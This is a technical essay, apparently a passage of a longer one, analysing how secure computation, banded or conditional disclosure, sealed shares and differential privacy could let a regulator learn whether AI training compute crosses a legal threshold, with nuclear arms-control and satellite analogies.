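If a regulator is already 95% sure that S is below T, then p = 0.05. The answer it expects, 0, provides only 0.074 bits of information, while an answer of 1 provides 4.32 bits. On average, the test provides 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits.

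The gap between 20.9 bits and 1 exaggerates the loss, because most digits of S are noise. With a standard error of 50,000 units, the last four digits contain almost no information about how much compute the operators supplied. If the true total is equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range, the reported sum provides about 3.3 bits of information about it, roughly as much as learning which of ten equal bands it lies in. On the same measure, b provides about 0.93 bits, more than a quarter as much as the sum does.

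### Two totals behind the same answer

Reported sums of 300,000 and 990,000 units both give b = 0. With a standard error of 50,000 and no prior lean towards either side of T, the first sum, 14 standard errors below T, makes it almost certain that the true total is also below T. The second is only 0.2 standard errors below, which leaves about a 42% chance that the true total is at or above T. A regulator that sees only b has to assign both cases the same chance, about 2%, which is the average over all reported sums below T.

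That could change what the regulator does. Suppose a missed crossing does ten times as much harm as an audit costs, so an audit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is at least 10%. A regulator that saw the totals would audit every run reported at about 936,000 units or more. Only 6.4% of the reports below T are that high, but they include 88% of the crossings that a test at T misses. A regulator that saw only b = 0 and assumed a 2% chance of a crossing would audit none of them.

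However, the regulator could have had the servers test S against 936,000 instead, as with a guard band, and it would have ordered the same audits based on b. When there are only two possible responses, and a higher total always strengthens the case for the same one, the best policy is a cutoff, so a bit showing whether the total reaches that cutoff is as useful as the total itself. The regulator loses useful information by not seeing the total when it has more than two responses to choose from, or when it can't know the right cutoff before the round.

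### Estimating an average from a series of answers

Repeated tests recover some of the lost information. Suppose the regulator tests each quarter whether the compute one developer rented from the five operators that quarter reached the threshold T, and the quarterly totals are normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation σ. If 16% of the answers are 1, meaning the total reached T, then θ is probably about one standard deviation below T.

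Statisticians measure the precision of such estimates with Fisher information. Twice as much Fisher information is worth as much as twice as many observations. The share that b keeps follows in four steps:

1. Seeing one quarter's total gives Fisher information of 1/σ².
2. Let d = (T − θ)/σ, the distance from the average to the threshold in standard deviations. The chance that b = 1 is 1 − Φ(d), where Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d.
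3. If θ rises slightly, this chance rises at a rate of φ(d)/σ, where φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d.
4. For a yes-or-no observation, the Fisher information is the square of that rate divided by the variance of b, which is Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)).

Dividing the result of step 4 by 1/σ² gives

share kept = φ(d)² / (Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))).

When T equals the average, d = 0, so φ(d) = 1/√(2π) and Φ(d) = 1/2. The share is then (1/(2π))/(1/4) = 2/π, or about 64%. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the same fraction for a normal measurement cut at its centre. *A Lower Bound for the Fisher Information Measure* (2013) gives an equivalent formula for a threshold at any distance from the average.

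| Distance from the average to T | Share of information kept | Quarters of answers worth ten quarters of totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 64% | 16 |
| 1 | 44% | 23 |
| 2 | 13% | 76 |
| 3 | 1.5% | about 690 |

The regulator therefore learns very little about a developer whose use is normally well below the threshold. If the developer's average use is two standard deviations below it, the regulator would need 19 years of yes-or-no answers to learn as much about that average as it could from two and a half years of totals.

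*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that one yes-or-no answer about a normally distributed number keeps at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the average, however the question is chosen and even if it depends on earlier answers. The regulator could stay near that limit by moving its cutoff each quarter to follow the average, but the answers would then no longer settle whether the total had reached the legal threshold.

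The 64% applies only to the normal distribution. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) gives a corresponding limit for a wider family of symmetric distributions. For the logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the limit is 75%.

The same loss occurs in other fields when researchers reduce a measurement to two categories. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender in health research, gives an example in which splitting a variable at its median weakens a study as much as discarding 36% of the data.

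These shares describe long series, and short ones can be worse. If the average total is two standard deviations below T, there is a 63% chance that 20 quarters will all produce zeros. The regulator could then put an upper limit on the average but couldn't estimate it.

The formula also requires the regulator to know σ. Otherwise, the regulator can learn only d from the answers. A series with 16% ones fits an average of 950,000 with a standard deviation of 50,000 as well as it fits an average of 900,000 with a standard deviation of 100,000. When T equals the average, b is 1 half the time however widely the totals vary, so the answers contain no information about the spread.

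### Uses that need the total

**Trend and early warning.** For a model's running total, the answers are a row of zeros followed by a row of ones, so the regulator learns only in which quarter the total crossed T. Consider two training runs:

| End of quarter | Run A | Run B | b for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630,000 | 290,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 750,000 | 295,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 870,000 | 298,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 990,000 | 300,000 | 0 |

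Run A grows by 120,000 units a quarter, or about 1,300 a day, so at that pace it will reach T about eight days into the next quarter. A regulator that saw the totals could prepare. One that saw only b would find out at the end of the quarter, about 83 days after the crossing.

Totals also help with longer forecasts. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If the largest run so far had used 300,000 units, the regulator could expect the first crossing in about ten months at that pace. With only a record of zeros, the regulator can't make this forecast because it has no total to start from.

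If lawmakers lower T to 900,000 units, the regulator can't tell which earlier periods with a 0 would have reached the new threshold. Run A was below it in the third quarter and above it in the fourth, but the regulator has a 0 for both. If lawmakers raise T instead, every old 0 remains correct, but an old 1 might now be a 0. The servers can run the test again with the new threshold if the operators have kept their committed figures, but the regulator then learns a second bit about each period.

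A regulator who sees the total can check it against other records. Suppose chip records show that the clusters assigned to a run could have performed at most 1,980,000 units of work. A reported sum of 990,000 implies that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed on average, which is what the operators in the running example assumed. A sum of 300,000 implies 15%, and the regulator would want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time. A regulator who sees only b wouldn't know to ask, because both sums give b = 0.

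*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar check, in which declared uses of compute should add up to the total estimated from sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. Kimpson and colleagues worked out what power readings can contribute to such a check. An honest data center should use no more energy than its declared number of operations times the highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead for things like cooling. A higher reading suggests undeclared work. The verifier can't calculate this limit without the declared number of operations.

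Even with that number, the check is weak. On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation in one 16-bit format, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. An operator could do its declared work with values that take less energy to multiply and use the energy saved for hidden work.

In the worst case, the power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format. A cheating schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41 times that amount. With the tightest restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059.

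If that last fraction held for the clusters in this example, it would come to about 117,000 units, almost twelve times the gap between 990,000 and T. Knowing the total would therefore help the regulator catch a grossly false report, but not confirm that a sum close to T was really below it. An auditor could also make the comparison at each operator's site, using that operator's own figure, without the regulator learning S.

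A regulator that never sees the total can't detect clustering just under the limit. Ansari compares splitting a training run among providers to structuring, in which money launderers break up payments to stay below reporting limits. According to one analysis he cites, the training of the language model BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been disguised as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP.

Totals could also reveal runs clustering just below the threshold. Suppose the regulator knows that nine runs used between 950,000 and 999,999 units and only one used between 1,000,000 and 1,049,999. If developers were ignoring the threshold, each of these ten runs would be about equally likely to fall on either side of it, and nine or more would fall below it only about 1% of the time. If the regulator saw only the test results, nine zeros and a one, it couldn't distinguish these runs from nine small ones and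 a large one.

Searches found no published measurement of whether AI training runs cluster just below the threshold. A developer may legally plan a run to stay below it, so clustering wouldn't prove a violation. But it could lead auditors to look for compute at a provider outside the reporting group.

**Scaling a response to the excess.** Suppose a law charged developers 10 euros for every unit above T. A run of 1,010,000 units would owe 100,000 euros, and one of 3,000,000 would owe 20 million. With b alone, the regulator would have to charge both the same. A flat charge also gives the developer of the smaller run a strong reason to cut 10,001 units and pay nothing. A rule based only on b can therefore encourage runs to cluster just below T, and the regulator couldn't detect the clustering from b.

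### The case for one bit

Under many rules, the regulator has no legal use for the total. Learning that a run used 990,000 units instead of 300,000, for example, wouldn't give it any new powers under the EU, California or New York thresholds. Collecting the total as well would mean holding sensitive information just in case it became useful.

The total is commercially valuable. At the chip speed and utilisation that operator 1 assumed, 990,000 units take about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost about 111 million dollars at an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour. A competitor who saw the total could therefore estimate what the developer had spent on the run, perhaps before the developer announced the model. If only two operators hosted the run, either could subtract its own figure from a leaked total and learn how much the other had supplied.

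Secrecy matters even more between states. Petrie and colleagues argue that current ways of checking AI development would require so much openness that they could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rivals. Their hardware would therefore certify only that a run had stayed below a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise power.

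Operators may also report more readily if nobody will see their figures, though no study seems to have tested this for compute. In the Boston wage study, companies submitted payroll data under this kind of protection, but the study does not show how many would have refused without it. Where reporting is compulsory, the main benefit might be that operators have less reason to challenge the rule in court or to choose the lowest defensible estimate. However, operators may also take less care with figures that nobody will read.

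The best argument for giving the regulator only one bit is that nobody can steal, subpoena or misuse a total that was never collected. A regulator might promise to use totals only for AI safety, but a later government could pass them to the tax authority or use them to decide which companies to subsidise.

This protection depends on deleting the masks, keys and shares at the end of each round. The operators' figures also remain in their billing systems, where a court could demand them. But an attacker would have to break into five companies instead of one government office to rebuild S.

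### Information barriers in nuclear arms control

Arms inspectors have faced a similar choice for decades. They may need to confirm that a container holds part of a nuclear weapon, but the owner can't let them learn how the weapon works. An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that processes the sensitive measurements and shows the inspectors only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

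On August 16, 2000, Russian officials watched US scientists at Los Alamos examine a nuclear weapon component behind an information barrier. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the equipment checked six properties, including whether the mass of plutonium reached a threshold. The mass test has the same form as testing whether the operators' combined compute reaches a threshold.

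Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe another barrier, TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories built to check whether an item matches a known type of weapon component. It works in four steps:

1. TRIS measures the gamma rays from a reference item, subtracts the background radiation and stores the result as a template of 17 numbers.
2. It signs the template with a secret key that it makes from two random numbers, one from the host country and one from the inspectors. Neither side can work out the key from its own number.
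3. When an item comes up for inspection, TRIS measures it and calculates how far the result differs from the template, allowing for measurement error and normal variation between items.
4. If this score is below 4, the display confirms the match. Otherwise it doesn't.

A steel plate separates the two processors inside. The "red" one handles the classified measurements, and the "black" one runs the inspectors' keypad and display. During a measurement, only whole-number codes can pass between them, each standing for a fixed message.

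The inspectors can't tell a score of 0.8 from one of 3.9, just as the regulator can't tell 300,000 units from 990,000. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, tested a similar system by measuring a plutonium ball 100 times, and every score was well inside the limit. With a working barrier, inspectors would see only 100 passes, so they wouldn't notice if the scores were drifting towards the limit.

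The inspectors' greater difficulty is knowing whether to believe the display. The host country supplies the equipment because protecting the classified data comes first, so the inspectors have to check that it works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that compromises the results. Tolk (2007), in a presentation for Sandia, calls this authentication.

TRIS offers inspectors two main ways to do this. They can compare a hash of its software with one from an identical machine that they know to be correct. They can also examine its steel case by scanning the welds, whose random crystal patterns identify the case, and looking for signs of drilling.

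These measures haven't solved the problem. Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier, mostly because inspectors found it hard to trust the hardware, the software and the stored template. They mention one US barrier, probably the one at Los Alamos, that its owner had approved for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

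At Los Alamos, the Russians saw the system measure two unclassified samples correctly, then chose one for it to measure again in secure mode. Such tests show that a system can give the right answer, but they can't rule out a hidden program that behaves differently when the system measures a real weapon component.

Glaser and colleagues suggest that authentication might be easier if the host made some features of the template public. In arms control too, hiding more of the data makes the answer harder to check. Sandia has nevertheless kept the basic design. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version that still separates a red side from a black side.

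Inspectors also need to know the context of a measurement. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a barrier that tests whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds a threshold. The two countries tested it on known samples and estimated its error rates in the laboratory, but they still had to work out how to interpret a pass or a fail for an unknown item.

In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a mock weapons facility in Britain. For security reasons, the British hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't explain how the containers were made. The inspectors couldn't assess the seals or the radiation detector, identify routes for removing material, or rule out that the hosts could fool the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy.

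A compute regulator could authenticate the calculation more easily, because it can publish the program and help choose who runs the servers. But it would have less reason to trust the inputs, because an operator can cheat just by typing in a smaller number. TRIS measures the object itself, so a host would have to fake the radiation.

Random audits would reduce that risk without revealing S. After all five operators have committed to their figures, the regulator could pick one operator at random and have an independent auditor check that operator's figure against its records. If the auditor can recognise a false figure, an operator that understates its compute every quarter has a 41% chance of going undetected for a year and about a 17% chance of going undetected for two.

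## Disclosing more than one bit and less than the total

Several designs would give the regulator an answer between the threshold bit b and the total S. It could learn which of a few bands the total falls into, or see the total only if it reaches T. It could also have custodians lock the total away for later, or accept an answer that contains random noise. The table shows what the regulator would learn from each design for the running example's sum of 990,000 units and for a sum of 1,200,000, using the noise settings worked out below.

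| Design | S = 990,000 | S = 1,200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold bit | 0 | 1 |
| Five bands | 75% to just under 100% of T | 100% of T or more |
| Conditional release | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| Sealed total | 0 now, 990,000 if someone opens it | 1 now, 1,200,000 if someone opens it |
| Noisy answer | 1 with a chance of 42% | 1 with a chance of 99.6% |

### Bands

Thresholds at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of T (250,000, 500,000, 750,000 and 1,000,000 units) divide the possible totals into five bands. Disclosing which band the total falls in provides at most log2 5, or 2.32, bits, a maximum reached only if all five bands are equally likely. If S is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,999,999, half of the possible totals lie in the top band, and the answer provides 2 bits on average. With a standard error of 50,000 units, the answer provides about 1.7 bits of information on the true total, compared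 with 0.93 for b and 3.3 for the reported sum.

Bands would distinguish the two training runs in the previous section, which both gave four zeros. At the end of the first quarter, run A is at 630,000 units, which puts it in the third band, while run B is in the second. Run A enters the fourth band at the end of the second quarter, just over six months before it crosses T.

With function secret sharing, the servers still open a single masked number. Each then evaluates its one comparison key on several shifted copies of that number, one for each edge. In Boyle and colleagues' construction, each server needs only one extra 32-bit correction per band. At ℓ = 32, the two keys together take 11,008 bits for five bands, compared with 10,752 for one interval. The earlier construction needed two pairs of keys per band, which would take about 354,000 bits.

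The saving depends on the edges being public. A regulator that wanted to hide one of them, such as a secret guard band, would have to use the older construction, in which only the dealer knows the edges.

The message to the regulator doesn't have to grow either. If the bands are numbered 0 to 4, each server can multiply its share of each band's bit by the band's number and add up the results. The regulator adds the two servers' totals and gets the band's number, which is 3 in the running example. With a garbled circuit, the servers could use four copies of the threshold circuit, which together take 124 AND gates and about 4 KB, not counting the input labels.

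If the result leaks, outsiders learn more from a band than from a yes-or-no answer. At the rental price assumed earlier, the fourth band corresponds to spending between 84 and 112 million dollars. The regulator can limit what a leak reveals by placing band edges only at totals where its response would change. An edge at 936,000 units, the audit cutoff in the previous section's example, would be more useful to the regulator than one at 250,000.

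### Opening the total only if it reaches T

The servers can multiply the shared sum S by the shared bit b and open only the product. The product is S if S is at least T, and 0 otherwise. The regulator can tell the two cases apart because a sum that reaches T is never 0.

The multiplication takes one Beaver triple, one more round and 128 bits of online communication between two servers. Function secret sharing avoids the extra round. Boyle and colleagues describe keys for functions that follow a straight line on one interval and are 0 elsewhere. With these keys, the servers get shares of two numbers instead of a single bit. The numbers are 1 and −r if S is at least T, and both 0 otherwise. The servers know c = S − T + r. Each multiplies its share of the first number by c + T and adds its share of the second, which gives shares of S or of 0. By the paper's formula, the keys take 13,120 bits.

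Releasing only the excess, S − T, still reveals S when S is above T, because T is public. The excess also doesn't distinguish an exact tie from a sum below T, because it is reported as 0 in both cases.

If the five operators run the protocol themselves, they can open the product of S and b without first making shares of it, which Malten and colleagues call public multiplication. Each operator multiplies its share of S by its share of b, adds a share of a random sharing of 0 and sends the result to the regulator. Any three shares of b would give the regulator b, but it needs all five results to get the product, so a single operator could block the release.

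Conditional release gives no early warning, since every sum below T looks the same to the regulator. Above T, the regulator can base its response on the excess, as with the charge of 10 euros per unit in the previous section. If S is again equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,999,999, the regulator learns 1 bit half the time and 20.9 bits the other half, or about 11 on average.

Operators also have a new reason to cheat if they can see the result. Suppose operator 1 enters 320,000 units instead of 310,000. The sum becomes 1,000,000, so the protocol reveals it, and operator 1 can subtract its own entry to learn that the other four have a total of 680,000. Sending the result only to the regulator prevents this.

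### Other conditions for opening a result

Veugen, Spini and Muller (2025), in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs*, had to prevent a similar trick. Their protocol lets organisations pool sightings of the traces left by cyberattacks. Each organisation enters how often it has seen a particular trace, or 0 if it hasn't. The organisations reveal the sum only if at least k of them entered a positive number.

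The protocol uses the binary digits of each organisation's sighting count to calculate an indicator, which is 1 if the organisation has something to report and 0 otherwise. If each organisation entered the indicator itself as a second number, an organisation with no sightings could enter 1 to help reach the quota and learn the others' sum.

Checking many binary digits takes many multiplications, so each organisation also enters the number of 1s among those digits. It then counts the 1s in that number, and repeats this until it reaches a number with only two digits. For counts of up to 127, this takes three numbers. One secure multiplication step then gives the number of organisations with sightings. Two combined checks confirm that every digit is 0 or 1 and that each organisation's numbers are consistent with each other.

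In a simulation on one computer, 20 organisations completed about three sums per second. The protocol assumes that most of them are honest.

The quota depends on the number of contributors, whereas the regulator's condition depends on their total contribution. With a quota of k = 2, the sum would be revealed if two operators contributed one unit each, but not if a single operator contributed 3,000,000. Veugen and colleagues also reveal the number of contributors when the quota isn't met, so the regulator would learn how many operators had hosted a run. Malten and colleagues mention that the Boston wage study likewise revealed some cells of its tables only if a threshold was met.

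A regulator could combine the two conditions and open S only if it reaches T and at least three operators contributed. This would protect runs with only two contributors, where either operator could work out the other's figure from a leaked total. The regulator would always receive b, so it would know if S had reached T even if S stayed closed.

Satellite operators similarly need to know whether two satellites may collide, but they regard the orbits as confidential. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol that lets two operators calculate the probability of a collision without exchanging orbital data. The calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. *Decade of Advancement* (Valdma and Veskus, 2025) describes ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency that is updating a 2015 prototype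 for the same purpose. ShareSat decrypts only the final results.

These systems give the operators the probability whether it is high or low, so they have no release condition like the regulator's. A version closer to conditional release would disclose the probability only when it exceeds the level at which one of the satellites should move.

Brandon, Stillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Final Security Frontier* that earlier satellite protocols hid more than they needed to. Anyone with a good ground station can find a satellite's position, so hiding it only adds work. The measurement uncertainty data need protection because they can reveal what sensors the satellite carries. With those data hidden, two satellites could run a collision-avoidance calculation in 7.38 seconds on radiation-tolerant hardware.

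### Sealing the total for later

In the reporting round described earlier, the servers delete their shares once the regulator receives b. They could instead keep the total sealed, so the regulator could test it again or open it with permission.

Three separate custodians, perhaps the regulator, a court and an auditor chosen by the operators, could hold the shares more safely than the two computing servers. Each server splits its share of S into three random parts and sends one to each custodian, who adds the two parts received. In the running example, the three results might be 2,000,000,000, 1,500,000,000 and 795,957,296, which add up to 990,000 modulo 2^32.

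| Custodian | First part | Second part | Third part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | – | 1,500,000,000 | 795,957,296 |
| Court | 2,000,000,000 | – | 795,957,296 |
| Auditor | 2,000,000,000 | 1,500,000,000 | – |

Each custodian lacks one of the three parts, so it learns nothing about S. Any two custodians together hold all three parts, so the total can still be recovered if one loses its records. Each custodian stores only 8 bytes per total.

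Suppose that a year later, lawmakers lower T to 900,000 units. The regulator and the court can act as the two servers. The regulator adds its two parts, the court uses the first part, and a dealer supplies a new mask and new keys. The test now gives b = 1 for the old total.

Opening a sealed total reveals S but none of the five operators' figures, provided that the servers have deleted the shares of each x_i. Opening all five operators' commitments would reveal each figure.

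The risk is that the total now exists in a form that two organisations can open together, so the regulator in this example needs the help of only one other custodian. A later government could also change the conditions for opening it.

Attackers also have more time, so they could break into the court this year and the auditor three years later. To guard against this, the custodians can regularly add large random numbers to the three parts that cancel in the sum. A part stolen before a refresh can't be combined with one stolen afterwards. The rule should also set a date by which the custodians must delete their parts.

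A narrower design would seal S × b instead of S. The custodians would then hold shares of 0 for every run below T, without knowing which runs those were. This would protect developers who stayed within the limit, but the regulator could no longer apply a lower threshold to old totals.

### Adding noise to the answer

Differential privacy limits how much any one input can affect what an observer sees. If one operator's figure changes by up to Δ units, the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

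The AboveThreshold algorithm applies this to a series of threshold questions. It uses noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at 0 and has a standard deviation of √2 times its scale. For quarterly tests of a running total, it has four steps:

1. Before the first test, draw noise with scale 2Δ/ε and add it to T. Keep this noisy threshold secret and use it every quarter.
2. Each quarter, draw new noise with scale 4Δ/ε and add it to the sum.
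3. If the noisy sum is below the noisy threshold, answer 0 and continue next quarter.
4. Otherwise, answer 1 and stop.

The privacy guarantee stays at ε no matter how many zeros come before the 1. Suppose an operator reports a higher figure, which raises every quarter's sum by up to Δ. Raising the noisy threshold by Δ would still produce all the zeros, and because the threshold noise has a scale of 2Δ/ε, that shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Keeping the final 1 as well requires shifting the noise in that quarter's sum by at most 2Δ, which contributes another factor of at most e^(ε/2). The same limits hold if the figure falls.

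Let Δ be 10,000 units, or 1% of T, and let ε be 1. The noise on the threshold then has a scale of 20,000 units, and the noise on the sum has a scale of 40,000. Their combined standard deviation is about 63,000 units, more than the standard error of 50,000 assumed for the operators' estimates. The table shows the chance that a single test gives 1, ignoring error in the estimates.

| Reported sum | Chance of a 1 |
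|---|---|
| 800,000 | 0.4% |
| 900,000 | 5% |
| 950,000 | 18% |
| 990,000 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1,050,000 | 82% |
| 1,100,000 | 95% |

When the total is exactly T, the answer has only a 50% chance of being right. The total must be about 103,000 units from T for the answer to be right 95% of the time. Each repeat of the test adds another chance of a mistake. If the total stayed at 800,000 units for 20 quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 8%.

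However, these settings hide only changes of up to 10,000 units in one operator's figure, about 3% of what operator 1 supplied. Hiding all of operator 1's 310,000 units would take 31 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of nearly 2 million units, about twice T.

The servers can add the noise with almost no extra work if the dealer draws it and gives them shares. They must keep their shares of the threshold noise from one quarter to the next.

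For a single test, AboveThreshold adds more noise than necessary. Laplace noise with a scale of Δ/ε, or 10,000 units, gives the same protection with a standard deviation of about 14,000. The regulator could see the noisy sum without weakening the guarantee, because differential privacy protects the individual figures, not the total. If the regulator wanted a noisy sum every quarter, the servers would have to divide ε among the quarters. With five or more quarters, each sum would need more noise than AboveThreshold adds.

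Noise is therefore a poor fit for a test that decides legal duties, because a developer could challenge a random answer in court. It makes more sense for statistics that a regulator publishes regularly.

### Finding the total by repeated questions

A regulator that can choose new thresholds doesn't need permission to see S. It can start in the middle of the possible range and halve the range with each answer. Suppose it knows that the total is below 2^21, or 2,097,152 units. For the running example, the search begins like this:

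| Test | Threshold | b | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 524,288 | 1 | 524,288 to 1,048,575 |
| 3 | 786,432 | 1 | 786,432 to 1,048,575 |
| 4 | 917,504 | 1 | 917,504 to 1,048,575 |
| 5 | 983,040 | 1 | 983,040 to 1,048,575 |
| 6 | 1,015,808 | 0 | 983,040 to 1,015,807 |

After 21 tests, only one value remains, 990,000. At 0.2 seconds per test, the search takes about four seconds. A limit of 20 tests would be almost useless, because the fifth answer already narrows the sum to a range of 65,536 units. That is not much more than the standard error of the estimates, so further answers add little information about how much compute the operators actually supplied.

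Thresholds fixed in advance reveal much less than thresholds chosen based on earlier answers. Four fixed thresholds can give only five different results, while four adaptive ones can give 16. With 21 thresholds, fixed ones divide the range into 22 bands and so reveal at most 4.5 bits, compared with up to 21 bits for adaptive ones.

Under conditional release, the servers reveal the total if it reaches the threshold. A regulator that can set the threshold to 1 unit can therefore learn any total above 0 with a single question.

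An operator that learns b and can resubmit its figure can also run the search without changing T, because raising its figure by 10,000 units has the same effect on b as lowering T by 10,000.

AboveThreshold would end the search early because it stops at the first 1, which in the example would probably come at the second test. The regulator could not then test that run again without a new allowance of ε.

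### Limits on further tests

The first safeguard is to write the thresholds into the rule before the operators submit their figures. The program hash that the regulator publishes at the start of the round should also cover the thresholds.

The servers should enforce this rule themselves. Each keeps a list of the tests it has run and refuses any that the rule doesn't allow. One honest server is enough to stop a search, because neither server can compute b alone.

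The limit on new thresholds should apply to each total rather than each quarter. A training run's running total stops changing once the run finishes, so a regulator allowed one new threshold per quarter could still narrow it down to a range of 65,536 units in 15 months.

The keys for the threshold test work with any T, so servers that keep them and the opened number c can test another threshold by adding the difference between the two thresholds to c. The dealer therefore can't limit the tests just by rationing keys, and this is another reason to delete the keys and c promptly. A garbled circuit is safer in this respect, because the garbler has to make a new one for every test.

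A public log lets the operators check whether everyone has kept to the rule. Each entry could list the run's registration number, the period, the thresholds and the program's hash, with signatures from both servers, but it shouldn't include the answers. If each entry also contains a hash of the one before, nobody can remove a test without leaving a visible break. The log can't reveal a test that both servers agree to hide, so the choice of servers still matters.

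A regulator may have a good reason for an extra test, for example when lawmakers change T. The regulator could then ask a court to approve a test of one named threshold against one named total. This limit matters most for sealed totals, because the custodians could otherwise repeat the search at any time until they delete their parts.
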